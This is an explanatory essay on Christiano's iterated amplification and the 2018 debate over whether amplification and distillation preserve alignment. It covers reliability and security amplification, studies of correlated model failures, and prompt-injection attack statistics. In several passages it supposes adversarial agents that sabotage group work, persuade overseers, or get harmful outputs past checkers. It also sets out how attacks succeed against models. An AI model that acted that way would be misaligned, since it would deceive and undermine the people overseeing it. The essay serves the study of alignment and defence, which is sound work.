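# The 2018 dispute over whether amplification preserves alignment

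## What amplification is, and what preserving alignment would mean

The researcher Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems, in a series of blog posts from 2016 onward. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI model. A new model learns to give the same answers on its own, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new model. Christiano hoped that each model would be more capable than the one before and would still be trying to help the people it worked for. In 2018 several critics argued that the method does not ensure that the models will keep trying to help. They argued that well-meaning helpers can together form a system with purposes that none of them has, and that a model that learns to copy such a system can go wrong in further ways.

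The dispute ran mostly through posts and comment threads on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two connected discussion sites. Christiano worked at OpenAI. He had joined after a doctorate in learning theory and later ran the language model alignment team there, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the critics, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Wei Dai, a cryptographer known for an early design for digital money, belonged to no institute. Christiano paid for criticism. According to his *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post on the difficulty of learning helpful behavior in small pieces, and Eric Langlois received $3,000 for a comment on hostile inputs.

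### Tasks that nobody can grade

A machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it did on each attempt. In Go, a few lines of code can supply one by counting the score. For labeling photographs or driving a car, a person can show the system what to do or judge what it does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses a third class of tasks, which it calls "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these jobs, or take in enough of the situation to tell whether an AI is doing them well.

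One option is to wait for results, but that is slow. A city that builds a transit system learns whether the design was good perhaps ten years later, far too late to train a learner that needs thousands of examples. The usual substitute is a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what people want. Christiano and his co-authors worried about what happens when a capable system optimizes hard for a proxy. For example, users' reported satisfaction is a decent proxy for long-term benefit to society until an AI learns to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

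Imitation avoids much of this danger, because a model that does only what a person would have done isn't rewarded for finding strange ways to score well. But it also can't do much better than the person. Christiano asked whether one could keep the safety of imitation without this limit. He proposed having the model imitate a person with many assistants, who could do better than a person alone.

### The loop

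The simplest version of amplification starts with a person, H, and a model, A[0], that has learned to answer questions roughly as H would. A[0] has no information that H lacks, but it runs fast and H can use as many copies as H likes.

In the amplification step, H takes a question too hard to answer alone, breaks it into subquestions, hands each to a copy of A[0], reads the replies and composes an answer. The usual notation for this combined system is Amplify(H, A[0]). It is slow and resource-intensive, but it should do better than either H or A[0] alone.

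Distillation makes it cheap. A new model, A[1], trains on pairs of questions and answers from the combined system until it can produce such answers directly. H then works with copies of A[1], which can take on harder subquestions than A[0] could, and the new combined system trains A[2]. Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, put the whole scheme in one line:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

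The overseer is the source of the training signal in each round. For A[0] the overseer is H alone, and for A[n+1] it is H together with copies of A[n]. The design is meant to keep the overseer a little smarter than the model it trains.

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives a deliberately tiny example. Somebody asks whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, which no copy of the model can answer alone. H asks the model how to measure solubility, and it answers that you see how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. H then asks how much salt dissolves in a liter and gets 360 grams, then asks the same about sugar and gets 2 kilograms. H combines these answers and replies that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. After distillation, the next model can give that answer in one step, and H can use it to help answer a larger question in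 chemistry.

Unlike that example, a second one from the OpenAI paper depends on what people want. H has to compare two designs for a public transit system, and asks how useful each would be, what each would cost and what might go wrong. The question of usefulness splits into the needs of particular routes and riders, and the question of cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Somewhere in the tree, H must decide how to weigh costs today against costs in thirty years, or one group of riders against another. No outside score settles these choices. The goal enters only through how H divides the question and combines the answers, and Christiano and colleagues intended the model to learn the goal in the same process as the skill.

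The collaboration can be inefficient. If ten copies together do ten percent better than one, the next model has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no careers or rivalries, which in Christiano's view made them easier to organize than a human team.

Suppose that H asks ten subquestions per round and that every model imitates its overseer perfectly. A[1] then behaves like eleven people: H and ten assistants who each think like H. A[2] behaves like 111 people, and A[6] like 1,111,111, although each round involves no more than one actual person. H doesn't have to handle every question, because another model can learn to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers.

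The starting point varies between accounts, which later caused some confusion. In the OpenAI paper, the first model answers at random. H gets gibberish from the assistants, ignores it, and answers the easy questions unaided. The model learns to answer those and improves from there. The paper's experiments were all on toy problems, and a short program stood in for H. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the paper, described the idea as "in its very early stages."

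The training method for the distillation step was also an open question. Distillation can train the new model to imitate the overseer's answers or to produce answers that the overseer will rate highly. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need training on ratings. The choice matters a lot for safety, because training for high ratings gives a model an incentive that imitation does not.

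### HCH

If nothing went wrong in training, the loop would approach what Christiano called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In January 2016 he asked readers to imagine a man named Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The idea of using a recursive acronym came from Yudkowsky.

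HCH is a definition rather than a design, since nobody can run an infinite tree of people. It was appealing because it uses one ordinary person's behavior to define something otherwise very vague, namely what that person would conclude with unlimited help and time to think. *Capability amplification* connects HCH to the loop. If we start with a policy that does nothing and amplify it repeatedly, every stage is a simple arrangement of calls to H, though the number of calls grows exponentially. Under mild assumptions the sequence settles on a fixed point, which Christiano described as very similar to HCH.

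Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, noted that training a model to imitate its own amplified version leads to HCH in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time. This idealization also separates two questions, and a person could be optimistic about one and pessimistic about the other. The first is whether HCH itself would be aligned. The second is whether a real model, with finite training, would end up pursuing what its training aimed at.

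Each person in the tree works only briefly, for a day in Christiano's usual description. Suppose the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity and H has never studied calculus. Perhaps no sequence of messages could teach H the theory within a day. The tree would then have to write the book without any one person in it understanding the subject. Christiano listed this as a hard problem of capability in 2016. It turned out to matter at least as much for alignment, because people who do not understand what they are working on have trouble noticing if it is harmful.

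### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 without studying human games, already worked along similar lines. It learns two functions of the board, one that predicts which move the program will end up choosing and another that predicts which side will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game, and uses the two functions to focus on the promising ones. The search generally finds better moves than the first function would have picked by itself. Training therefore adjusts that function to match the search's choices more closely, which makes the next search stronger.

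Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, interpreted AlphaGo Zero's training as his own loop of amplification and distillation applied to Go. Search is the amplification step, since it calls a fast, weak judgment many times to produce a slow, strong one. Training the move predictor is the distillation step. AlphaGo Zero's result was good evidence that such a loop can greatly improve performance without stalling.

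AlphaGo Zero is much weaker evidence about alignment. Every game of Go ends with a winner under fixed rules, so the purpose of the program's play can't drift, however strange that play becomes. OpenAI made the same distinction in its announcement, describing AlphaGo Zero's method as reinforcing an existing training signal and iterated amplification as building one from scratch. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, added that people judge a Go program only by how well it plays, so the comparison tends to hide the distinction between what a system can do and what it is trying to do. Christiano himself wrote that a tree search toward some simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He hoped that a different kind of amplification, closer to letting a well-disposed agent think for longer, might make the agent both smarter and better disposed.

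### Trying to help, and succeeding

Whether amplification "preserves alignment" depends on what "alignment" means, and Christiano used the word more narrowly than many of his readers. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition concerns motive. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned AI may also misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano later called this idea "intent alignment", which makes the restriction clearer.

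This definition makes it easier for amplification to preserve alignment, because a mistake doesn't count as a failure of alignment. The combined system is still aligned if it picks the worse transit design because H misjudged the maintenance costs, but not if it picks a design because that choice serves some goal of its own.

However, it is hard to define what "trying" means for a machine. Christiano conceded that the definition was "extremely imprecise," and warned against simply inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people are not aiming at that. The word is no easier to apply to a group. When a million helpers each work on a fragment of a task, it is unclear how to tell what the group as a whole is trying to do.

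Partly for this reason, Christiano relied on a second notion, corrigibility. In the AI safety literature, a corrigible system is, roughly, one that lets people correct it, and the standard example is a machine that does not resist being switched off. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) broadened the term to cover an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix their mistakes, keeps them informed, spares them unpleasant surprises, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. An AI would be aligned in Christiano's terms but not corrigible if it had a correct definition of someone's long-term values and took control away from that person for a while to serve those values faster.

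Corrigibility was attractive because it might repair itself. An agent with slightly distorted values will ordinarily build successors with the same distortion or a worse one. A corrigible agent has a reason to do better, because even a rough idea of what its overseer wants includes the overseer's wish for that idea to become more accurate. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction" and compared the path of such systems to a walk along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. On this view, the values of a growing combined system might drift a little during amplification, but the system would notice and correct the drift as long as it stayed corrigible. Christiano called the argument "not at all formal," and it does not establish how large a disturbance such a system could correct.

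### The two claims

The loop relies on two claims being true in every round. The first is that amplification preserves alignment, meaning that if A[n] is trying to help, then H working with many copies of A[n] forms a system that is also trying to help. The second is that distillation preserves alignment, meaning that if that system is trying to help, then the model that learns from it, A[n+1], is too. If A[0] is aligned and both claims hold, then by induction every later model in the series is aligned.

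Amplification and distillation can fail to preserve alignment independently of each other. A critic of the amplification step can accept that every helper means well and still doubt that their good intentions govern what the whole group computes. Distillation makes the new model fast by discarding the tree of subquestions. Christiano and colleagues counted this as a strength of their method, but it also removes the reasoning that a person could have read and checked. The new model learns to match the answers by whatever internal route training finds, and that route will generally look nothing like the steps H took.

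Christiano regarded both claims as targets for research. In another 2017 post, which a commenter quotes under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he gave a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art agents.

Christiano also needed to assume universality, the property that enough copies of an agent, suitably arranged, could reach any level of ability. This assumption can't be separated from the argument about alignment, because there is a tradeoff between ability and alignment. H can make the tree safer by refusing every question that looks risky and ignoring every argument H can't follow, but a tree of such people will accomplish less. Christiano wrote in 2016 that the more guarded the human in HCH is, the less capable the system is and the more likely it is to reflect that human's interests. He did not know whether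 a prudent person could have both ability and alignment.

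## 2016: errors that multiply, and reliability amplification

The induction from A[0] to every later model assumes that each agent in the tree is aligned every time H calls it. No trained model is likely to be that reliable. In October 2016 Christiano pointed out that naive amplification makes the problem worse, because the combined system is more capable than its parts but less reliable.

Suppose H's answer depends on ten decisions by copies of the model. Each decision is bad 1% of the time, independently of the others, and one bad decision ruins the answer. The chance that all ten are fine is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the answer is bad about 9.6% of the time. If the next model imitates this system faithfully, each of its decisions will be bad 9.6% of the time, and an answer that depends on ten of them will be bad about 63% of the time. After a third round, almost every answer would be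 bad.

Christiano used "bad decision" to mean one that could be adversarial, not just mistaken. He imagined drawing an agent from a distribution in which a fraction 1 − ε of the agents are aligned, behaving well on every input, and the remaining ε are adversaries that may do anything. The goal was to use many draws to build an agent of similar ability whose probability of being an adversary is much smaller than ε.

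### A vote among three

Christiano called this reliability amplification. For a single decision, the procedure samples three agents. They talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. Each agent can approve any number of the three proposals, and the group adopts the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

When ε is 1%, all three agents are sound about 97% of the time. In about 0.03% of groups, at least two are bad, and voting offers no protection. In the remaining 2.9%, one bad agent faces two sound ones. If these groups chose at random, the bad proposal would win a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be 1%. Any benefit therefore has to come from sound agents recognizing each other, or each other's proposals, better than chance.

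If the two sound agents always outvote the third and failures are independent, the failure rate falls to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. At least one of ten such decisions fails about 0.3% of the time, compared with 1% for the single agent. Another round of voting and combining lowers the rate to about 0.03%, so the system becomes both more capable and more reliable.

This depends on a low initial error rate. If the rate starts at 5%, the same procedure raises it to 7% after one round and 13% after two; the break-even point is about 3.5%. It also depends on the sound agents winning the vote nearly every time. If the vote only halves the error rate, from 1% to 0.5%, at least one of ten decisions still goes bad about 5% of the time.

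Reliability amplification is more necessary for imitation than for training on ratings. A model that imitates an overseer who behaves badly 1% of the time learns to behave badly 1% of the time. But if the overseer rates actions from 0 to 1, bad ratings 1% of the time shift an action's average rating by at most 0.01. A model that maximizes its average rating should therefore still avoid very harmful actions. Christiano regarded this as a form of reliability amplification that comes with reinforcement learning, though he thought a model that learned imperfectly might still need explicit reliability amplification.

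### Why ordinary redundancy is not enough

Engineers can easily protect a computation from random faults by running it three times and taking the majority result. This triples the computation required and cuts an error rate of ε to roughly 3ε². Christiano thought his own problem was considerably harder.

A majority vote relies on a question having one right answer, so that all the sound computations agree. But two sensible planners can easily propose different transit systems. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among them at random. Three agents will usually give three different answers. If they have no way to reach agreement, there may be nothing to distinguish the bad answer from the good ones, and no amount of voting will get the failure rate below 1%. Christiano's agents therefore talk before they vote.

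Tasks with many steps also require a shared plan. Three sound agents might each propose a good first move from a different plan, and only the agent that proposed a move knows how to follow it up. Once the group picks a move, it depends on that agent for the rest of the task, and if that agent fails, the other two can't take over. Christiano wanted the agents to develop a common plan that any of them could continue. He thought it would also be enough for any two to agree on a plan, as long as the third could arbitrate when one of them failed.

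The agents also need roughly balanced abilities. Christiano's extreme case was a group of two friendly humans and a malicious superintelligence, which would probably get its way despite being outnumbered. If ε is 1%, a group of three contains at least one bad agent about 3% of the time. If a bad agent wins whenever it is present, voting roughly triples the failure rate. A less dominant bad agent can still tip the choice between two seemingly sound proposals toward the one with a flaw the other agents can't see.

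Finally, each agent has a fixed period to work in, and criticizing other agents' proposals leaves it less time for its own. So reliability amplification makes the group less capable, and Christiano didn't know whether anything could offset the loss.

### The condition for net progress

Amplification therefore buys ability with reliability, and voting buys reliability with ability. Christiano hoped to alternate them and come out ahead on both. Suppose that a capability step adds Δ′ to ability and makes failures R′ times as frequent, while a reliability step subtracts Δ from ability and makes failures R times rarer. He wanted a procedure for which

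Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

The logarithms appear because, in this model, failure rates multiply from step to step while ability adds up. Offsetting the increase in failure rate from one capability step takes log R′/log R reliability steps, each of which lowers ability by Δ. The net gain in ability is therefore Δ′ − Δ × (log R′/log R), and the condition requires this to be positive.

If a capability step makes failures ten times as frequent and each vote only halves them, restoring reliability takes about 3.3 votes, so the step must add more than 3.3 times as much capability as one vote loses. If each vote instead cuts failures from 1% to 0.03%, the same step needs to add only about two thirds as much capability as one vote loses.

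In the best case, where sound agents always agree on a good answer, the condition becomes easy to meet as errors get rarer. The error rate after a vote is proportional to ε², so halving ε doubles the factor by which voting reduces errors. But combining decisions multiplies a small error rate by a roughly constant factor. Christiano concluded that the scheme was almost guaranteed to work in this case if ε started low enough. He expected real agents to do worse, with a vote cutting errors by only some constant factor. He called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". The reliability of the human and of the training method would also limit how far errors could fall.

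### Failures with a common cause

Christiano republished the proposal in early 2019, and a commenter asked what could cause the failures it was meant to correct. If an agent is very likely to fail on certain questions, voting makes failure on those questions more likely. For instance, if each agent fails on a question 60% of the time, a group of three fails on it about 65% of the time. The model of ε assumes instead that a bad agent is bad whatever the input. But Christiano planned to keep his agents safe by giving them only small, harmless inputs, and the commenter asked why any failures would remain for voting to correct if that worked.

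Another commenter objected that three identical agents are no better than one. Christiano agreed that the method works only if the agents fail independently, and said that his definition required a benign agent to be benign on all inputs. He treated inputs that mislead every copy as a separate problem, security amplification. Rohin Shah summarized both proposals in a newsletter on alignment research. A week after covering reliability amplification, he was still confused about it, and he declined to give an opinion on security amplification.

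In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gave the example of a failure in which, on one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of copies of him would rarely contain more than one with that urge, so the others could outvote it.

An equivalent is harder to find for a trained model. Three calls to A[n] run the same network. Random sampling makes their outputs differ, so one call may make a mistake that another avoids. But if training has given the network a harmful goal, all three calls have that goal. Drawing the agents from separate training runs would help only if the runs went wrong in different ways.

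Even a small chance of shared failure limits how much adding voters can help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, models a common cause that makes every voter fail with probability π; otherwise, each voter fails independently with probability α. All m voters therefore fail with probability π + (1 − π)α^m. Adding voters shrinks α^m toward zero but does not change π, so the probability that all fail cannot fall below π. For a majority vote among three, the failure rate is π + (1 − π)(3α² − 2α³).

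The table applies this to agents that each fail 1% of the time, assuming that sound agents win every vote in which they are a majority and that common causes of failure affect each of the ten decisions independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Vote of three | Ten decisions, three voters each | Ten decisions, unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| One tenth | 0.12% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
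| Half | 0.51% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| All | 1% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

If one failure in ten has a common cause, the answer built from ten decisions is already slightly less reliable than a single agent. Even with unlimited voters, it would be only about as reliable as a single agent. Reliability can therefore increase in every round only if shared failures are a small fraction of all failures and become rarer as the rounds go on.

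### A million steps without an error

Language models have since made it easy to test voting on a large scale. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves one disk at a time between three pegs and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

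Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call receives the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER keeps sampling until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the winner is right with probability

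1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. Suppose that calls fail one time in a thousand. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. A lead of two raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. This works only if p is above one half.

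MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. The errors in its individual answers were close to independent. In a pilot, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were malformed or too long, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the shared errors, but a few steps remained unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle.

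This is good evidence that voting can stop random slips from accumulating over a very long chain of work, which Christiano's arithmetic seemed to rule out for naive composition. But Towers of Hanoi avoids most of the difficulties he listed. Given the strategy, each position has one correct move, so the votes only have to match. The prompt supplies the shared plan, and the voters are equally able and never talk to one another. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classifies MAKER's voting as random redundancy and leaves general debate between models outside its main theory, because messages in a debate can be persuasive and wrong. Christiano's agents have to talk to one another, which gives a bad agent a chance to persuade the others.

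Meyerson and colleagues also suggest that small, isolated steps would make AI safer, partly because independent agents would find it harder to collude. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it had no saboteur among the voters and the strategy was fixed in advance. Voting corrects errors in carrying out whatever strategy is in the prompt, so it would also correct errors in carrying out a harmful one.

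### How often models fail together

Other studies have found much more shared failure than MAKER did, mostly on harder questions and across different models. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), so no vote or other rule that selects one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%.

Knowing how often pairs of models fail together isn't enough to estimate this ceiling. If three voters are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time or never. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model fitted to pairwise errors predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2.1% of problems, less than half the true figure.

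The form of the question also mattered. When Chen posed 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each of them right. Without the options, there were ten that no model got right. This is a bad sign for amplification because its agents mostly have to write their own answers.

Models also often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors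 in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a person monitoring a group of models may be unable to tell a shared failure from genuine agreement.

Shared failure explains only some of the disappointing results. Votes also do badly when weak models outnumber a strong one, which is a benign version of Christiano's problem of balanced abilities. Across all 455 possible groups of three from Chen's 15 models, a majority vote on a hard benchmark scored on average ten percentage points below the group's best member. Among models of similar quality, a mixed group beat repeated samples from the best single model by about 2.7 points. This suggests that a voting scheme should use several different models of about the same strength, whereas the basic loop uses many copies of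 one.

### Independent checkers

Any method that counts matching answers fails in Christiano's case of 99 good answers, but checkers can approve an answer they would never have produced themselves. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, September 2026) tested this approach. One model generates an answer, and several checkers vote on it without seeing each other's votes. If too few approve, the generator tries again.

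Two small experiments used old models and six checkers. In one, a user falsely insisted that the model's answer to a math problem was wrong, and GPT-4o-mini then answered incorrectly 62% of the time. With the checkers, 15.6% of accepted answers were incorrect, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. In the other, a customer-service bot revealed a secret password in 22% of its responses to a particular attack. With the checkers, 3.2% of accepted responses were unsafe.

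Watts and Sokol also prove that, with well-chosen settings, the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checkers rises. They estimate that both tasks could reach one failure in a trillion at roughly 110 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer. The proof assumes that the possible answer with the highest approval rate is safe. If checkers are more likely to approve some harmful answer than any safe one, adding checkers and requiring more approvals favors the harmful answer. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can fully guarantee that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe when there are enormously many possible answers.

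That condition is much harder to trust if the generator is trying to get bad output approved. A model with a harmful purpose might search for the errors that look best to a checker, whereas a model making honest mistakes has no tendency to favor them. If the checkers are copies of the same model, they may share its purpose and approve the errors. Watts and Sokol tested neither situation. Their generators erred because they were pressured or tricked, and their checkers reviewed the output as instructed.

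Christiano funded a researcher's project to study failures inside the amplification loop. The plan was to deliberately make the overseer in the 2018 OpenAI experiments fail, measure whether amplification and distillation raised or lowered the failure rate, and find out whether explicit reliability amplification was necessary. The researcher left the field in 2020 after running only initial experiments with a tiny model on easy tasks.

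## 2016 to 2018: inputs that mislead, and security amplification

Voting among copies does not protect against an input that misleads all of them. Christiano gave the example of a clever argument that persuades a copy of him to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies saw the same argument, all ten would sabotage the work.

Using different models as voters helps less than one might hope, because an attacker who can fool the most resistant one has a good chance of fooling the rest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in prompt injection, which means planting malicious instructions in text that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Attacks that beat the most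 resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

In October 2016 Christiano used the term "security amplification" for the problem of combining copies of an agent into a group that is harder to mislead than any one of them. He measured security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent behave badly, meaning that it "fails to do even roughly what we want." The share of inputs that are harmful matters less, because an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. He wanted each round to multiply the difficulty, so that an attack might take twice as long to find after one round and a thousand times as long after ten.

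Developers now publish something close to this measure. VentureBeat reported figures on how many attempts an attacker needs against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, so some test cases were probably easy to attack and others very hard. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. One number can't describe how secure such a model is, and Christiano made the same point about his own measure.

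He set two conditions on a solution. The starting agent must already be fairly secure, since nothing can be done with one that fails on ordinary inputs. The method must also remove flaws without anyone having to identify them, because the attackers may be smarter than the defenders.

### Meta-execution

Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, keeps every agent from seeing the whole input. It is built on messages, which consist of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. If somebody sends the system a long letter, the first agent sees only a question like "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", in which [blue] is a pointer to the letter.

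An agent can open a pointer to see one more piece, create a new agent, send a message to an agent and read the reply, or finish by answering whoever asked. Each agent sees only a few messages at a time and carries out only a small part of the reasoning, so none holds the whole line of reasoning. The system can assemble its final output from answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code number of the next character is even.

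Agents never alter existing messages. An agent that sorts a list returns a new list instead of changing the old one. Christiano made this rule for safety, because if agents could change shared data, each would need to know how all the others were relying on it. Under the rule, an agent only has to reply accurately and helpfully to the message it receives. A budget limits the total work. The first agent might start with a billion operations. It uses one whenever it views or sends a message, and it must give part of the remainder to any agent it consults.

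A few agents look directly at small pieces of the input, and the rest read only what other agents have written. The agents try not to write anything that might cause another agent to make a mistake. An attacker who controls the input therefore has to get something harmful past agents that are trying to keep it out. Christiano hoped this would make attacks harder to find, but he considered it an open question whether meta-execution could work at all while preserving alignment. Even if it did, he expected it to be hard to tell whether security had improved.

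### Three test cases

Christiano tried the idea on three imagined flaws. In the first, an agent fails badly whenever it sees or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire", and it doesn't know the phrase is dangerous.

Under meta-execution, an agent would receive a message like "the string with list of characters [x]". It could split the string into words and assign each word to a separate copy of itself that answers questions about that word. Another agent could then represent the sentence abstractly, as a claim that some person lacks some property, with pointers in place of the person and the property. The group might understand the sentence without any member reading it.

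The agents must still write messages, and an attacker could try to steer one of them into writing the dangerous phrase. Christiano proposed that agents vary their wording at random, which makes it hard to force any particular unusual phrase. A long computation might still produce the dangerous phrase by chance, but reliability amplification could handle occasional accidents. He thought that if the phrase were as common as "one more", the starting agent would be too insecure to help.

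This seems to take a lot of computation for a letter of a thousand words, but the splitting can happen over several rounds. One round breaks the letter into sentences, and a later round makes it safer to handle each sentence by breaking it into words.

His second case was an argument that is far more convincing than it should be. A system much smarter than people might be able to persuade them of almost anything. Handling words with care does not protect against this, because someone eventually has to judge the argument.

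Christiano suggested judging an argument abstractly. An agent would ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], and other agents would examine the parts. He called an evaluation incorrect if someone who fully understood how it worked would not think they should have been persuaded. Suppose an argument convinces the group and the record of the group's reasoning looks sound, but the conclusion is wrong. Perhaps one step was misleading, and another round can break that step down. Otherwise, the sequence of steps as a whole was misleading.

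This second possibility led Christiano to concede that there might be a fixed point, meaning a convincing argument whose evaluation also looks convincing, as does the evaluation of that evaluation, and so on. If such an argument exists, more rounds can't make an attack harder than finding it. He couldn't construct a plausible example, and thought an argument that survived so much scrutiny might simply be "convincing for endorsed reasons." But each level of scrutiny uses copies of the same agent, so an argument that exploits a blind spot in the agent could survive every level without being any good.

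In the third case, the weak point is an intuition that nobody can break down. A person might answer a question in twenty seconds without being able to explain the answer. Most such answers may be fine, but a thought experiment about simulations and torture could make the person panic and respond irrationally. An attacker could make an important decision depend on that response.

The group could ask a question in many random variations, look at the responses to similar questions, and check the question's description for signs that intuition is unreliable there. It could also treat the response as one piece of evidence among many. These precautions should catch an intuition that fails only under a particular wording. They help much less if the intuition is wrong under every wording, though Christiano doubted that there were clear grounds for calling that a flaw.

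He considered all of this informal and thought people could test it by playing the agents themselves. For instance, they could pick a simple idea and see whether a group could make good decisions without any member ever encountering it, even when someone chose the inputs to bring it up. He had experimented with meta-execution for part of a summer and came away more optimistic.

### A measure of complexity

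In 2018 Christiano restated the argument in terms of the complexity of queries, meaning anything one can ask over a text channel. Let k₀ be the complexity below which queries are too simple to break down, and let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest query that works as an attack on one person. If kₐ is greater than k₀, a group can break any dangerous query into pieces simpler than kₐ, which are therefore safe. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a person. Building groups out of groups raises this minimum complexity further, until no attack is simple enough for anyone to find.

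The argument requires five steps:

1. define a procedure for breaking queries down;
2. define a suitable measure of complexity;
3. show that every query above k₀ breaks into strictly simpler pieces;
4. show that every query below k₀ is safe;
5. show that the group behaves corrigibly whenever all its members do.

Meta-execution was the procedure. To measure complexity, Christiano imagined picking a query at random by any strategy that wasn't actively malicious. He might type random characters, or ask about an event in his life. If µ(Q) is the probability that he ends up with query Q, its complexity is

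k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit makes a query half as likely. A 40-bit query would turn up about once in a trillion random draws. The measure also applies when an attacker chooses queries deliberately. It then expresses the effort behind the selection as the number of random draws that would be needed to match one of the attacker's choices.

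To link a query to its parts, Christiano added one more strategy, which he would use half the time. He would pick a random query, imagine answering it, and choose one of the N subqueries that came up. Suppose that the queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on all give rise to the same subquery, Q′. Each of these superqueries provides a way to reach Q′, so

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ)/2N

The sum runs over all the superqueries. The N is there because he picks one of N subqueries, and the 2 because he uses this strategy only half the time.

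For example, "when did [a] happen?" could be a subquery of "did [a] help cause the Great Depression?" or of "did [a] result from the Spanish flu?" The more questions a subquery could have come from, the simpler it must be.

Suppose that N is 16 and that each superquery has a complexity of 40 bits, or a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. If 64 superqueries lead to the subquery Q′, its probability is more than 64/32 × 2⁻⁴⁰, or 2⁻³⁹, so it is at least one bit simpler than they are. With 32 superqueries, the upper bound on the complexity of Q′ is 40 bits, the same as theirs. With only 4, the bound is 43 bits, which doesn't guarantee that Q′ is simpler than the superqueries, although it may be for other reasons.

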